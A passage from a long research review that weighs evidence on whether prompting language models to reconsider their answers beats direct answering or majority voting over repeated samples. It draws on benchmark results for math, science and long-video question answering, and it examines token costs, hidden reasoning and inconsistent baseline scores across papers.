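Written reasoning can't correct a fact that the model has misread, unless the mistake leads to a contradiction. Suppose the pen question appears in a photograph, and the model reads the total as 2.80 dollars instead of 2.60. Correct algebra then gives 40 cents for the pen. This wrong answer passes if the model checks its work, because 0.40 + 2.40 = 2.80.

Newer and much stronger models have the same weakness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

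The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and letting models reason for longer helped far less there than on text and symbolic tasks. Longer reasoning is different from an added rethink step, but a rethink step that only produces more text would face the same obstacle.

Given several chances, the top five models could solve every family of related questions, but on average they solved only 85.8% of the families consistently. So a model may misread a picture on one attempt and read it correctly on the next. Rereading its own description wouldn't necessarily reveal which attempt was wrong.

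The 73% figure depends on how Kelly and colleagues chose their questions. At least one of five models had to answer each original question wrong at least once in four tries. The benchmark therefore focuses on things models were bad at in mid-2026, and doesn't show how often they misread ordinary images.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts mistakes in more detail, covering 8,573 wrong first answers by 24 models to 522 tasks that call for a quick intuitive judgment about an image. Perception errors caused 53% of the failures and faulty logic only 5%. Another 41% involved things the image doesn't show, such as an earlier event, a person's motive or a quantity hidden behind an obstacle. Reasoning might help with some of those, since the model has to infer them from what it sees. But the two most common single causes were missing a decisive visual clue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a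 person or a person's role (20%).

A model is better placed to correct its answer if it can inspect the image again than if it can only write more about it. In the CoFIRE experiments, for example, searching a video for new frames fixed a much larger share of mistakes than looking at the same frames again. But more inspection doesn't guarantee better answers. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 questions about scientific images, with tools to run code and inspect the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Models also often answered wrongly after inspecting an image at length. The benchmark compares different models, so it doesn't show how more inspection would affect any one of them.

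### Expert-level science

Rethinking should help with difficult science questions if reasoning helps most on long chains of deduction. Tang and colleagues tested their ReThinker system on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, almost half of which are about math. Using Gemini 3 Pro, ReThinker answered 52.2% of the 2,158 text-only questions correctly, compared with 38.3% for Gemini 3 Pro alone.

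We can't attribute all of that difference to rethinking, because ReThinker also runs five attempts in parallel, selects one answer, and can search the web and run code in every phase. It's also unclear whether the comparison model had the same tools, since the paper lists the model's score under models with tools but elsewhere describes it as "used directly". On two other benchmarks, where the text states that Gemini 3 Pro had tools, the gains were much smaller. ReThinker went from 79.0% to 81.6% on GAIA, which tests practical tasks such as web research, and from 87% to 90% on XBench-DeepSearch, which tests search. Each gain is about three tasks out of roughly 100.

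A separate test comes closer to isolating the rethinking. Tang and colleagues ran 500 of the exam questions with a weaker model, OpenPangu-72B, and measured how often at least one of the five attempts was right after each stage. First, every attempt produces an answer. Then the model answers again, seeing the question and its previous answer. Finally, a critic reconsiders the result. The researchers tried three versions of the critic:

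| Stage | At least one right answer in five |
|---|---|
| First answer | 38.0% |
| Second answer | 39.4% |
| Critic that sees only the final answer | 40.4% |
| Critic that also sees a summary of the work | 42.0% |
| Critic that sees the summary and a list of points to improve | 43.2% |

Answering a second time got seven more of the 500 questions right, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. The full critic got another 19 right. Most of those 19 came from telling the critic what the earlier work had done and where it seemed weak, much as specific findings helped RCoT and Self-Refine.

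These percentages are the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five, which isn't the same as the accuracy of a typical answer. Tang and colleagues give enough detail to estimate that accuracy. Among questions with at least one right answer, the average number of right answers rose from 2.1 to 2.6 when the critic took over. A typical attempt was therefore right about 16.5% of the time before the critic (0.394 × 2.1/5) and 22.5% after it (0.432 × 2.6/5), a gain of 6 points, which is considerable from such a low start.

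It is harder to tell how much of the 6-point gain comes from rethinking and how much from new searches. The critic used the tools 3.7 times less often than the earlier stages did, so it wasn't simply repeating the research. But one successful search by the critic can settle a question. The gain therefore comes from revising with tools available, and intrinsic self-correction might achieve less.

The system then picks one of the five answers and reconsiders this choice as well. Its first choice was right on 141 questions (28.2%). After several rounds and some further adjustments, it was right on 153 (30.6%). One round of choosing again gained seven right answers when the model was shown how confident it had been in its earlier choices, measured by the probabilities it had given to its own words. Without this information, the round lost some right answers.

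### What counts as answering directly?

To get direct answers, researchers often just switch off a model's thinking mode, ask for a short reply or check that the output has no separate block of reasoning. In each case, the model can still reason in the response itself, for example by writing "2p + 2 = 2.60, so 30 cents" in about a dozen tokens.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, examined what models write when told not to think. They tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4, on yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They measured the text around the answer in three ways:

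- The share of responses that contain nothing except the answer.
- How closely any text before the answer relates to the question, using a model that compares meanings.
- The share of responses whose text contains an actual step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option.

For the last measure, GPT-5.5 read each question and the text before the answer, without knowing which model wrote that text or whether the answer was right. Restating the question didn't count as inference. Five people labeled a sample of the same texts, and their labels agreed with GPT-5.5's 98.8% of the time on average.

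These are the shares of responses that contained inference:

| Question type | Thinking mode off | Also told to answer "without any reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended math | 99.7% | 62.0% |

In one example, the task is to find the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. Qwen3-32B was told to answer directly without reasoning, but it still assigned a variable to the width, solved for it using the Pythagorean theorem, and multiplied to find the area before answering 50. When the same question included a proposed answer and asked only whether it was correct, the model replied only "yes".

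Hidden reasoning makes the gain from reasoning look smaller than it is. Let h be the share of supposedly direct responses that contain reasoning, and suppose that those responses are as accurate as ones written with thinking on. Then:

measured gain = (1 − h) × (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without reasoning)

Suppose a model is right 85% of the time with reasoning and 40% without, a true gain of 45 points. If 62% of the "direct" responses contain reasoning, the measured gain is 17 points. If 99.7% do, the measured gain is about 0.1 points, and reasoning seems useless.

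The formula is only a rough guide. A few lines of hidden reasoning probably help less than a long chain of thought, which would make the bias smaller. Models may also skip the reasoning on questions that are easy for them, so the truly direct responses may look better than they would on an average question.

Forcing a model to answer first gives some idea of what the bias can hide. Lei and colleagues started the model's response with "The answer is" and an open box, so that the next thing it wrote should be the answer. They did this with the three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and compared the result with ordinary responses with thinking off:

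| Question type | Thinking mode off | Forced to answer first | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 83.9% | 74.7% | −9.2 |
| Multiple choice | 77.7% | 59.9% | −17.8 |
| Open-ended math | 83.8% | 32.8% | −51.0 |

The 51-point loss on math probably exaggerates the value of reasoning, because the opening also confused the models. Some left the box empty, never closed it or reasoned inside it. Others filled it, explained their answer and then gave a different one, following the answer-think-answer pattern without being trained to. The researchers scored only the first box, so these later corrections didn't count. Telling the models not to reason lowered their scores by about 15 points on open-ended math, but most of those responses still contained reasoning. The value of reasoning for these models probably lies between the two figures.

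The form of the answer matters even when the problem stays the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers as yes/no and open-ended questions, and tested Qwen3-32B on all three versions with thinking off. The model wrote out its reasoning for 87% of the multiple-choice versions, 37% of the yes/no versions and 90% of the open-ended ones. Its accuracy was 77.8%, 78.9% and 52.6%, respectively. Two benchmarks on the same math could therefore show different gains from reasoning just because one supplies possible answers.

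Hidden reasoning is also most common where reasoning is likely to help. With thinking off, the Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out reasoning for 60% to 86% of the science and math questions in MMLU, a large four-option multiple-choice test. For Qwen3-32B, the share was 60% in science and math but 4% in the humanities. A comparison between subjects would therefore underestimate the gain in science and math much more than in the humanities.

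The video results are much less prone to this problem. VideoAuto-R1's first answers averaged 8 tokens, and the direct answers of the other three models averaged 4 to 18. Answers that short can hold a brief calculation at most, so reasoning hidden in the direct answers probably doesn't explain the contrast between VideoMMMU and the perception benchmarks.

### How training brings the reasoning back

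Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason in a mode meant for direct answers, even when the model starts out answering fairly briefly. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this in three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each has a thinking mode and a no-thinking mode that share parameters. In no-thinking mode, the software inserts an empty block of reasoning before the response, as if the model had already finished thinking.

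The researchers trained the models on math with GRPO in no-thinking mode only, then tested them on 90 AIME problems with two attempts at each. This is what happened to the largest model:

| | No-thinking mode, before training | No-thinking mode, after training | Thinking mode, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 43% | 74% |
| Average tokens | 2,700 | 7,200 | 16,000–18,000 |
| Words such as "wait" per response | 1.3 | 13.0 | 120–130 |

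The last two figures in the right-hand column are ranges covering all three models. Even before training, the "no-thinking" responses averaged 2,700 tokens, so they were full written solutions rather than direct answers. Training made them longer and more like the model's own thinking.

Counting "wait" is a poor way to measure revision, so Zhu and colleagues also used two other measures. They had the original model calculate how probable each response would be in thinking mode and in no-thinking mode. In 94% of comparisons, the response after training fitted thinking mode better than the original no-thinking response did, where 50% would mean no change. They also compared the model's internal activity in the two modes while it read the same text. Training moved this activity 56% of the way from no-thinking mode to thinking mode, measured along the line between them.

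To test whether the trained model's resemblance to thinking mode caused its higher accuracy, the researchers intervened on its internal activity. They first used the original model to find a small part of this activity, 8 dimensions in each layer, that differed between the modes. While the trained model wrote its responses, they kept resetting those dimensions to the values the original model would have had. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%, compared with 18.9% for the original model in the same test, so the reset removed 75% of the gain. Resetting 8 dimensions chosen for their large overall variation removed 22%, and resetting random ones removed none. Giving the original model the trained model's values transferred half of the gain.

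These percentages are based on small numbers, and the whole gain is 40 more correct responses out of 180. The large difference between the main test and the two controls is more persuasive than the exact 75%. All three models also belong to one family.

GRPO revives the thinking even though it rewards only the final answer. Zhu and colleagues found that, among responses to the same question, the right ones resembled thinking mode slightly more than the wrong ones, so making right responses more likely also favors that style. A single training update on such data moved the model slightly toward thinking mode. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among the responses to each question, the update moved the model slightly the other way.

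Training of this kind narrows the measured gap between thinking and not thinking, from 57 points to 31 for the largest model. But the improved responses were more than twice as long and contained more reconsideration. Researchers who use such a model as the direct baseline for a rethink template are therefore partly comparing one form of rethinking with another, and the template will seem to add less than it does.

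This doesn't affect the version of Qwen2.5-VL that Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to give only answers, because its responses stayed at 2.5 tokens on average. It also scored no higher on VideoMMMU than the original model (54.4% against 54.7%). Without room to write out reasoning, it couldn't improve as the Qwen3 models did.

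## Is reconsidering an answer better than trying again from scratch?

Reconsidering an answer is usually no better than trying again from scratch, at least on questions with a short answer and for models not specially trained to revise. For the same number of tokens, such a model normally does as well or better if it answers the question several times and returns its most common answer. Reliable feedback or training in revision can change this, and some tasks don't produce answers that can be counted this way.

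A revised answer that beats a single first attempt is weak evidence for revision, because the template also used more tokens. With three rounds of feedback, Self-Refine calls the model seven times, once for the draft and twice per round. Those seven calls could instead have produced seven separate attempts. The reflection gain compares the final answer with the initial one, so it can't show whether revising is a better use of the tokens than making separate attempts.

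### Accuracy against cost

Self-consistency means sampling several independent answers to one question and returning the most common. The answers can differ because the temperature is above zero. If eight attempts at the pen question give 30 cents five times, 60 cents twice and 90 cents once, the method returns 30 cents.

If each of three attempts has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least two are right is:

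p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that a majority of three independent attempts is right is 64.8% at p = 0.6 and 35.2% at p = 0.4. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, point out that with more attempts, this chance approaches 100% if p is above one half and zero if it is below. The right answer can still win with less than half of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. For example, a right answer with 40% of the votes beats six wrong ones with 10% each.

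An evaluator can measure the accuracy of this vote with one attempt, two, three and so on, and plot it against the tokens used. A rethink template is worth the extra tokens only if its accuracy is above that curve. Suppose that each attempt takes 300 tokens, and that accuracy is 70% with one attempt, 74% with three and 76% with four. A template scores 73% using 1,000 tokens. That is a third of the way from three attempts (900 tokens) to four (1,200), where the curve is at about 74.7%. The template is 3 points more accurate than a single attempt but 1.7 points less accurate than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens.

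### The first comparisons

In the 2023 paper discussed earlier, Huang and colleagues also tested multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read each other's answers and then answer again. The method's inventors had compared it with a vote over three answers, although the debate itself used more. Huang and colleagues ran it with GPT-3.5 on the whole of GSM8K and matched the number of responses:

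| Responses | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate scored more than 6 points higher than a single response, which scored 76.7%, but it showed no such gain over a vote among the same number of responses.

Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to seven strategies and several models, including GPT-4, with a limit of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency beat debate and Reflexion on four of five datasets and did about as well on the fifth, HotpotQA. Debate fell behind as its answers became more alike from round to round.

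Reflexion did worst of the three methods, mainly because its judge was unreliable. Reflexion with GPT-4 easily beat self-consistency when it used the known answer to decide whether to retry, but fell below it when GPT-4 was the judge. In a separate test on GSM8K, GPT-4 approved 99.2% of right answers but also about 84% of wrong ones.

Tree of Thoughts was an exception. In this method, a model proposes partial solutions, rates them and drops the weak ones. With GPT-4, it beat voting on the Game of 24 even when both used the same amount of compute, though with GPT-3.5 it did worse. The method's accuracy dropped steeply when random ratings replaced GPT-4's, so the model's judgment was useful on this puzzle.

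The study used only 100 questions per dataset and gave no measure of uncertainty. Differences of a few points could therefore have been chance.

### A test at equal token cost

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the comparison with statistical tests. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. The seven methods were:

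- Chain of thought: one solution, always choosing the most probable token.
- Plan-and-Solve: one solution, with a plan first.
- Self-Refine: three rounds of critique and rewriting.
- Reflexion: up to three retries, but only if the model judges its answer wrong.
- Forced Reflexion: three rounds of reflection and retrying, whatever the model thinks of its answer.
- Best-of-8: eight solutions, from which the model picks one.
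- Debate: three copies of the model and two rounds, ending in a vote.

All seven methods were run on the two smaller models and four of them on the largest, which makes 36 comparisons. Some passages in the paper still describe an earlier version with two models and 28 comparisons. No method had access to the correct answers.

For the baseline, each model solved every question 16 times. Mirzaei repeatedly drew sets of one to 16 solutions from this pool and took a vote, which gave the whole curve without new runs for each point. Each method's token count included everything it wrote, including critiques and verdicts. When that count fell between two points on the baseline curve, Mirzaei drew a straight line between them, as in the example above. The true curve lies slightly above this line, so the comparison slightly favors the methods.

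With 36 comparisons, about two would look significant at the 5% level by chance even if no method made any difference. Mirzaei used the Holm correction, which makes the cut-off stricter when there are more tests. With seven methods, the smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large by chance) must be below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6, and so on.

The table shows each method's accuracy minus that of self-consistency with the same compute, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons within the column.

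| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
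| Best-of-8 | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |

No method was significantly better than repeated sampling, and ten results were significantly worse. Only the losses of 14.1 and 10.1 points remain significant under a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons. With 150 questions, the test could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more, so it doesn't rule out small benefits.

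Mirzaei groups Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and Best-of-8 as methods in which the model inspects its own output. All 18 results for these methods are negative. Mirzaei chose this grouping after seeing the results, and it leaves out ordinary Reflexion, in which the model also judges its own answers. But all 16 results are also negative for the grouping fixed in advance, which includes debate instead of Best-of-8.

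Self-Refine had the same accuracy as a plain chain of thought in five of the six columns and was 2.6 points lower in the other. On GSM8K with the smallest model, both scored 72.0%, but Self-Refine used 1,784 tokens per question and the chain of thought used 292. When the model instead spent 1,784 tokens on new attempts and voted on the answer, it scored 78.3%, 6.3 points higher than Self-Refine.

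### Why did Reflexion score well on the smallest model?

Reflexion never retried with Qwen2.5-1.5B because the model marked its first answer correct on all 300 questions. More than a quarter of its GSM8K answers and over half of its MATH-500 answers were wrong. Without retries, Reflexion was just a single chain of thought followed by a short verdict. The 3-billion-parameter model marked its first answer correct on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions, so Reflexion did retry on the rest, but it did slightly worse than sampling.

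Evaluators who test a template that triggers rethinking only in some cases should report how often it does so. The scores were also noisy. On GSM8K, the smallest model got 74.0% with Reflexion and 72.0% with a chain of thought, although the two procedures should have produced the same solutions.

### Choosing an answer or counting answers

Best-of-8 allows a cleaner test, because one can take the same eight solutions and count their answers instead of asking the model to pick one:

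| Model and test | Model picks | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Counting did significantly better with the two smaller models, but the difference with the largest could be due to chance. The smallest model often didn't judge the solutions at all. It picked the first one on the list about three quarters of the time.

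The gap closed mainly because the largest model usually picked the most common answer. It chose a different answer on only 8 of the 150 GSM8K questions and 24 of the MATH-500 questions. When it did and one of the two answers was right, its pick was right only 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. Its picks would have to be right more than 50% of the time in these cases to beat always choosing the most common answer.

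A check for cut-off answers weakens the result for the 7-billion-parameter model. The 1,024-token limit on each response cut off some long MATH-500 solutions. This puts methods that rely on one solution at a disadvantage to voting, which can leave out unfinished attempts. On the 109 questions where every method gave a readable answer, Best-of-8 went from 2.4 points below the sampling curve to 2.7 above it, a significant difference. Self-Refine was still 4.5 points below the curve, but that gap was no longer significant. These 109 questions are easier than the full set, so neither comparison is conclusive.

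### Why fresh attempts have an advantage

A model that can see its earlier answer tends to repeat it. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared up to eight independent solutions with up to eight written one after another, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 models and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Independent solutions did better on both AIME 2025 and programming problems.

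The researchers then tested three explanations. The vote itself wasn't the main cause, since voting over the successive solutions didn't close the gap. The longer context wasn't the main cause either, since Gemini's accuracy was 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before each programming problem and 62.2% without it.

The third explanation, a lack of exploration, fitted best. Successive solutions resembled each other more than independent solutions did, and the models thought much less before writing the successive ones. In one chain, Qwen3-14B gave nearly the same faulty argument twice in a row and reached 147 both times, but the correct answer was 735. On AIME 2025, the neutral prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than a request to find problems.

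Gu and colleagues compared revision with independent attempts using the same number of solutions, but they did not match the number of tokens. Because the models produced less reasoning when revising, the independent attempts probably used more tokens, which makes the comparison less fair to revision than Mirzaei's.

In programming, feedback from outside the model nearly closed the gap between revising a solution and starting again. When the software reported errors from all the tests, including those normally hidden, successive solutions caught up with independent ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. A programmer who already has a complete set of tests could use revision this way.

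### When revision wins

A model trained to revise can gain more from correcting its answers than from starting again. Kumar and colleagues tested their SCoRe model with two ways of generating 32 solutions to each MATH problem. Sampling all 32 independently and voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Sampling 16 and having the model correct each one once raised it by 10.5 points.

The two approaches work well together because the first attempts supply variety and the revisions improve them. But comparing equal numbers of solutions doesn't ensure equal numbers of tokens, and the model also has to read an earlier solution for each revision. A stricter comparison would include 32 samples from a model trained to answer only once.

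Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, report a much larger advantage for revision without any such training. They tested five open models with 20 billion parameters or more on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Each model wrote three, six or nine solutions, either independently or in sequence. Working in sequence scored higher in 43 of the 45 comparisons. With six solutions on AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% in sequence and 30.0% independently.

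The limit of 4,096 tokens per solution may explain much of this. Reasoning about an AIME problem often takes far more. When an independent attempt runs out of tokens, the next one has to start over, while the next step in a sequence can continue the unfinished work. Splitting the budget into pieces this small therefore puts independent attempts at a disadvantage, even though the total token budgets were equal. An experiment that let each attempt finish could give a different result.

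The AIME sets also have only 30 questions each, and the paper's tables don't fully agree. For gpt-oss-120b with six solutions on AIME 2024, the sequence scores 66.7% in one table but at most 56.7% in another, the same as for independent attempts.

### Time and input tokens

Independent attempts can run at the same time, while each revision can't start until the previous one is finished. On Mirzaei's machine, the smallest model wrote about 58 tokens per second. At that speed, Self-Refine's 1,784 tokens would take about 31 seconds. Six independent attempts contain the same number of tokens in total, but they would take about 5 seconds with enough hardware to run them side by side at full speed. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge this delay as a drawback of their method.

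Counting only written tokens also flatters revision, because a model has to read its earlier work before it can revise. Wang and colleagues give the monetary cost of a method as:

cost = price per input token × input tokens + price per output token × output tokens

In Mirzaei's Best-of-8, the model read between 1.25 and 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, because it had to read all eight solutions before picking one. With repeated sampling, it read at most 0.37. Counting input and output tokens equally increased the 3-billion-parameter model's loss on MATH-500 from 14.1 points to 16.8. Mirzaei didn't store enough text to calculate this for Self-Refine, Reflexion or debate, but all three reread material that plain sampling never uses.

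### Tasks with no answer to count

Voting only works when a program can recognize that two answers are the same. Two good summaries or proofs rarely match word for word, so voting can't find a majority. The practical alternatives to revision are then to pick one attempt at random or have a model judge the attempts, and revision may well beat those. The large gains from Self-Refine in writing tasks therefore don't conflict with its losses here.

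*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) tested revision on competition proofs, with a model trained to check its own work. The model wrote 32 proofs per problem and revised each up to seven times. Average quality rose with more revisions. Selecting proofs by the model's own ratings, instead of by a vote, gave proofs that were much better than average.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad that combines many attempts, revision guided by a checker, and a separate stage that selects the final proof. The system's developers also tried aggressively filtering out weak proofs, but this removed some that would later have led to correct ones.

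### Do the results hold for stronger models?

Voting adds fewer points when a model is already nearly always right. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, had eight reasoning models answer 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test five times each. Voting over the five answers added between 0.4 and 1.7 points for six of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and 3.9 and 4.9 points for the other two, which were small.

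These small gains can still remove a large share of the errors. GPT-5 went from 97.3% to 99.0% by correcting 18 of its about 28 wrong answers without making any right answers wrong. But it scored 98.8% in another run with single answers, so its first answers in this test may have been unusually poor.

In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MATH-500 rose from 98% to 99.2% with three attempts and 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost for the latter. A model, rather than a vote-counting program, picked the most consistent answer.

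On hard questions, voting can hurt because a model often repeats the same mistake. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt two small models on 56.6% and 65.7% of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that voting helped on easy questions but was neutral or harmful on hard ones. Even on the questions with the most agreement, the most common answer was right only 42% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and test.

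Agreement between runs can still help a user decide when to trust an answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested models working as agents and found that a vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. But when all three runs agreed, GPT-5 and two other models were right 87% to 88% of the time, 6 to 14 points above their usual accuracy. The runs agreed on 54% to 62% of the questions, so a system could use its rethink step only on the rest.

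None of these results shows that revision overtakes sampling in the strongest models. Mirzaei's largest model has 7 billion parameters, and the reasoning models that Gu and colleagues tested are well behind the best of late 2026. A weaker baseline is easier to beat, but revision has little to fix in a model that rarely makes mistakes. A useful test on current models would need questions they often get wrong and enough tokens for each attempt to finish.

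## How can templates be compared when inputs, wording and answer extraction differ?

To compare two templates fairly, a researcher has to run both on the same model with the same questions and inputs, and grade the answers by the same rule. Scores from different papers rarely meet these conditions. In long-video question answering, one untrained model's score differs between papers by more than revision typically adds.

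### How much does one model's score vary?

Most of the video systems discussed so far started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so several papers report its score on LongVideoBench without further training. The VideoAuto-R1 paper lists 60.9%, and the CoFIRE paper lists 53.9%. The Reflect-R1 paper lists 53.9% in its main comparison and 48.6% in its test of reflection. The highest score is 12.3 points above the lowest, while Reflect-R1 gained only 2.8 points on this benchmark by revising its answers.

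The two scores of 53.9% are really one, because Lin and colleagues copied their baselines from the Reflect-R1 paper. When they ran the untrained model through CoFIRE's own procedure, 51.1% of its first answers were right. Another figure comes from Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TimeSearch-R*, a system that learns to search a video for relevant frames as it reasons. All these scores are for the same untrained model:

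| Test | Frames | VideoMME | MLVU | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, reflection test | Up to 768 | 61.0% | – | 48.6% |
| Lin and colleagues, own procedure | Up to 768, plus 8 sharper ones | 57.7% | 56.0% | 51.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, main comparison | 768 | 61.3% | 57.9% | 53.9% |
| Pan and colleagues | 768 | 65.1% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 64 | 63.1% | – | 59.7% |
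| Liu and colleagues | 256 | 66.0% | – | 60.9% |

The number of frames can't explain the differences on its own, since the best LongVideoBench scores come from the runs with the fewest frames. Resolution may be part of the reason. A video model converts each frame into tokens, so if the total is limited, using more frames lowers the resolution of each. CoFIRE's preview has at most 768 frames and 15,360 tokens. Qwen encodes frames in pairs, so with 768 frames, each gets at most 40 patches of 28 by 28 pixels, or about 177 by 177 pixels. Liu and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens for up to 256 frames. By the same calculation, their frames could be about 317 pixels square with 256 frames, or 634 with 64. Chen and colleagues give a limit of 192 patches per frame, about 388 pixels square, but no limit on the total.

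The instructions differed too. Liu and colleagues asked only for a final answer in a box, while CoFIRE's procedure makes the model request frames and follow a set format before it answers. The 48.6% in the Reflect-R1 paper is the accuracy of the model's first answers, given before a second prompt told it to review them, so that prompt can't have caused the drop from 53.9%. Chen and colleagues don't explain the gap. The two figures for VideoMME differ by only 0.3 points, which is also odd, because a general fault in the setup would probably have lowered scores on both benchmarks.

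On MLVU, another long-video benchmark, whether Reflect-R1 shows a gain depends on the baseline. It scores 69.8%, which is 11.9 points above the score its own paper reports for the untrained model but 0.4 points below the score the TimeSearch-R paper reports for the untrained model. Both papers report using 768 frames.

Scores for trained systems also vary between papers. TimeSearch-R gets 66.6% on VideoMME in its own paper and 62.7% in the table that CoFIRE's paper copied. Lin and colleagues report that CoFIRE averages 67.0% over three benchmarks, 1.7 points above its strongest competitor, Reflect-R1. If they had used TimeSearch-R's own published scores, it would have been the strongest competitor at 66.1%, and the lead would have been 0.9 points. CoFIRE's 64.5% on VideoMME is below the untrained model's 66.0% in the VideoAuto-R1 paper. But the untrained model scored much lower in CoFIRE's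 procedure, so these two numbers can't be compared and don't show that CoFIRE's training was useless. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their main table compares complete systems, and they ran a separate comparison under one protocol.

Even a single paper can contain two scores for the same system. Reflect-R1's final accuracy on VideoMME is 63.5% in the main comparison and 61.7% in the table on reflection. Lin and colleagues ran its official code and got 62.6%. The three scores span 1.8 points, more than the 1.4 points Reflect-R1 gained from revision on this benchmark.

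### What happens to a lead when the inputs match?

Liu and colleagues compared VideoAuto-R1 with Video-R1, a reasoning model discussed earlier. In *Video-R1*, Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025) found that the model's VideoMME score rose from 57.4% with 16 frames to 59.3% with 32 and 61.4% with 64. A version with ten times as much reinforcement learning scored 61.8% with 64 frames.

The main table in the VideoAuto-R1 paper uses the 61.8%, and the text says that VideoAuto-R1 beats Video-R1 by 5.5 points. But Liu and colleagues had also re-tested Video-R1 themselves, with up to 256 frames and 16,000 video tokens. It then scored 64.3%. Their appendix gives VideoAuto-R1's scores with the same 256-frame limit, so a reader can work out the lead on matching inputs:

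| Benchmark | Scores in the main table | Lead | Scores with up to 256 frames | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 67.3% against 61.8% | 5.5 | 67.3% against 64.3% | 3.0 |
| MMVU | 69.7% against 65.0% | 4.7 | 68.6% against 65.4% | 3.2 |
| VideoMMMU | 58.6% against 51.4% | 7.2 | 56.7% against 52.4% | 4.3 |

VideoAuto-R1 is still ahead on all three, but each lead shrinks by a third to almost a half. The re-tested copy of Video-R1 may not be the one with the longer training, in which case part of the change comes from the model rather than the inputs.

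The leads on MMVU and VideoMMMU shrink partly because of how the main table was compiled. Liu and colleagues tested 64, 128 and 256 frames and reported the best score on each benchmark, following the practice of Qwen's developers. They did the same for the untrained Qwen model, which makes that comparison fair, but not for the scores they copied from other papers. Reporting only the best score also hides how much the gain depends on the number of frames. On VideoMMMU, VideoAuto-R1 beat the untrained model by 4.1 points with 64 frames, 1.9 with 128 and 4.0 with 256.

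### How can one separate the template from the input?

Suppose a paper reports that direct answering scores 60.0% with 64 frames and a revising template scores 64.0% with 256. The gain looks like 4 points. Two more runs show where it comes from. These numbers are made up:

| | 64 frames | 256 frames | Effect of more frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 60.0% | 63.2% | +3.2 |
| Revising | 60.5% | 64.0% | +3.5 |
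| Effect of revising | +0.5 | +0.8 | |

From the top left, adding frames first gains 3.2 points, and then adding revision gains another 0.8. If revision is added first, it gains 0.5 points and the frames then gain 3.5. Averaged over the two orders, the frames add 3.35 points and revision adds 0.65, so about five sixths of the gain came from the input. Revision seems to help slightly more with 256 frames, but the difference of 0.3 points is only three questions in a thousand.

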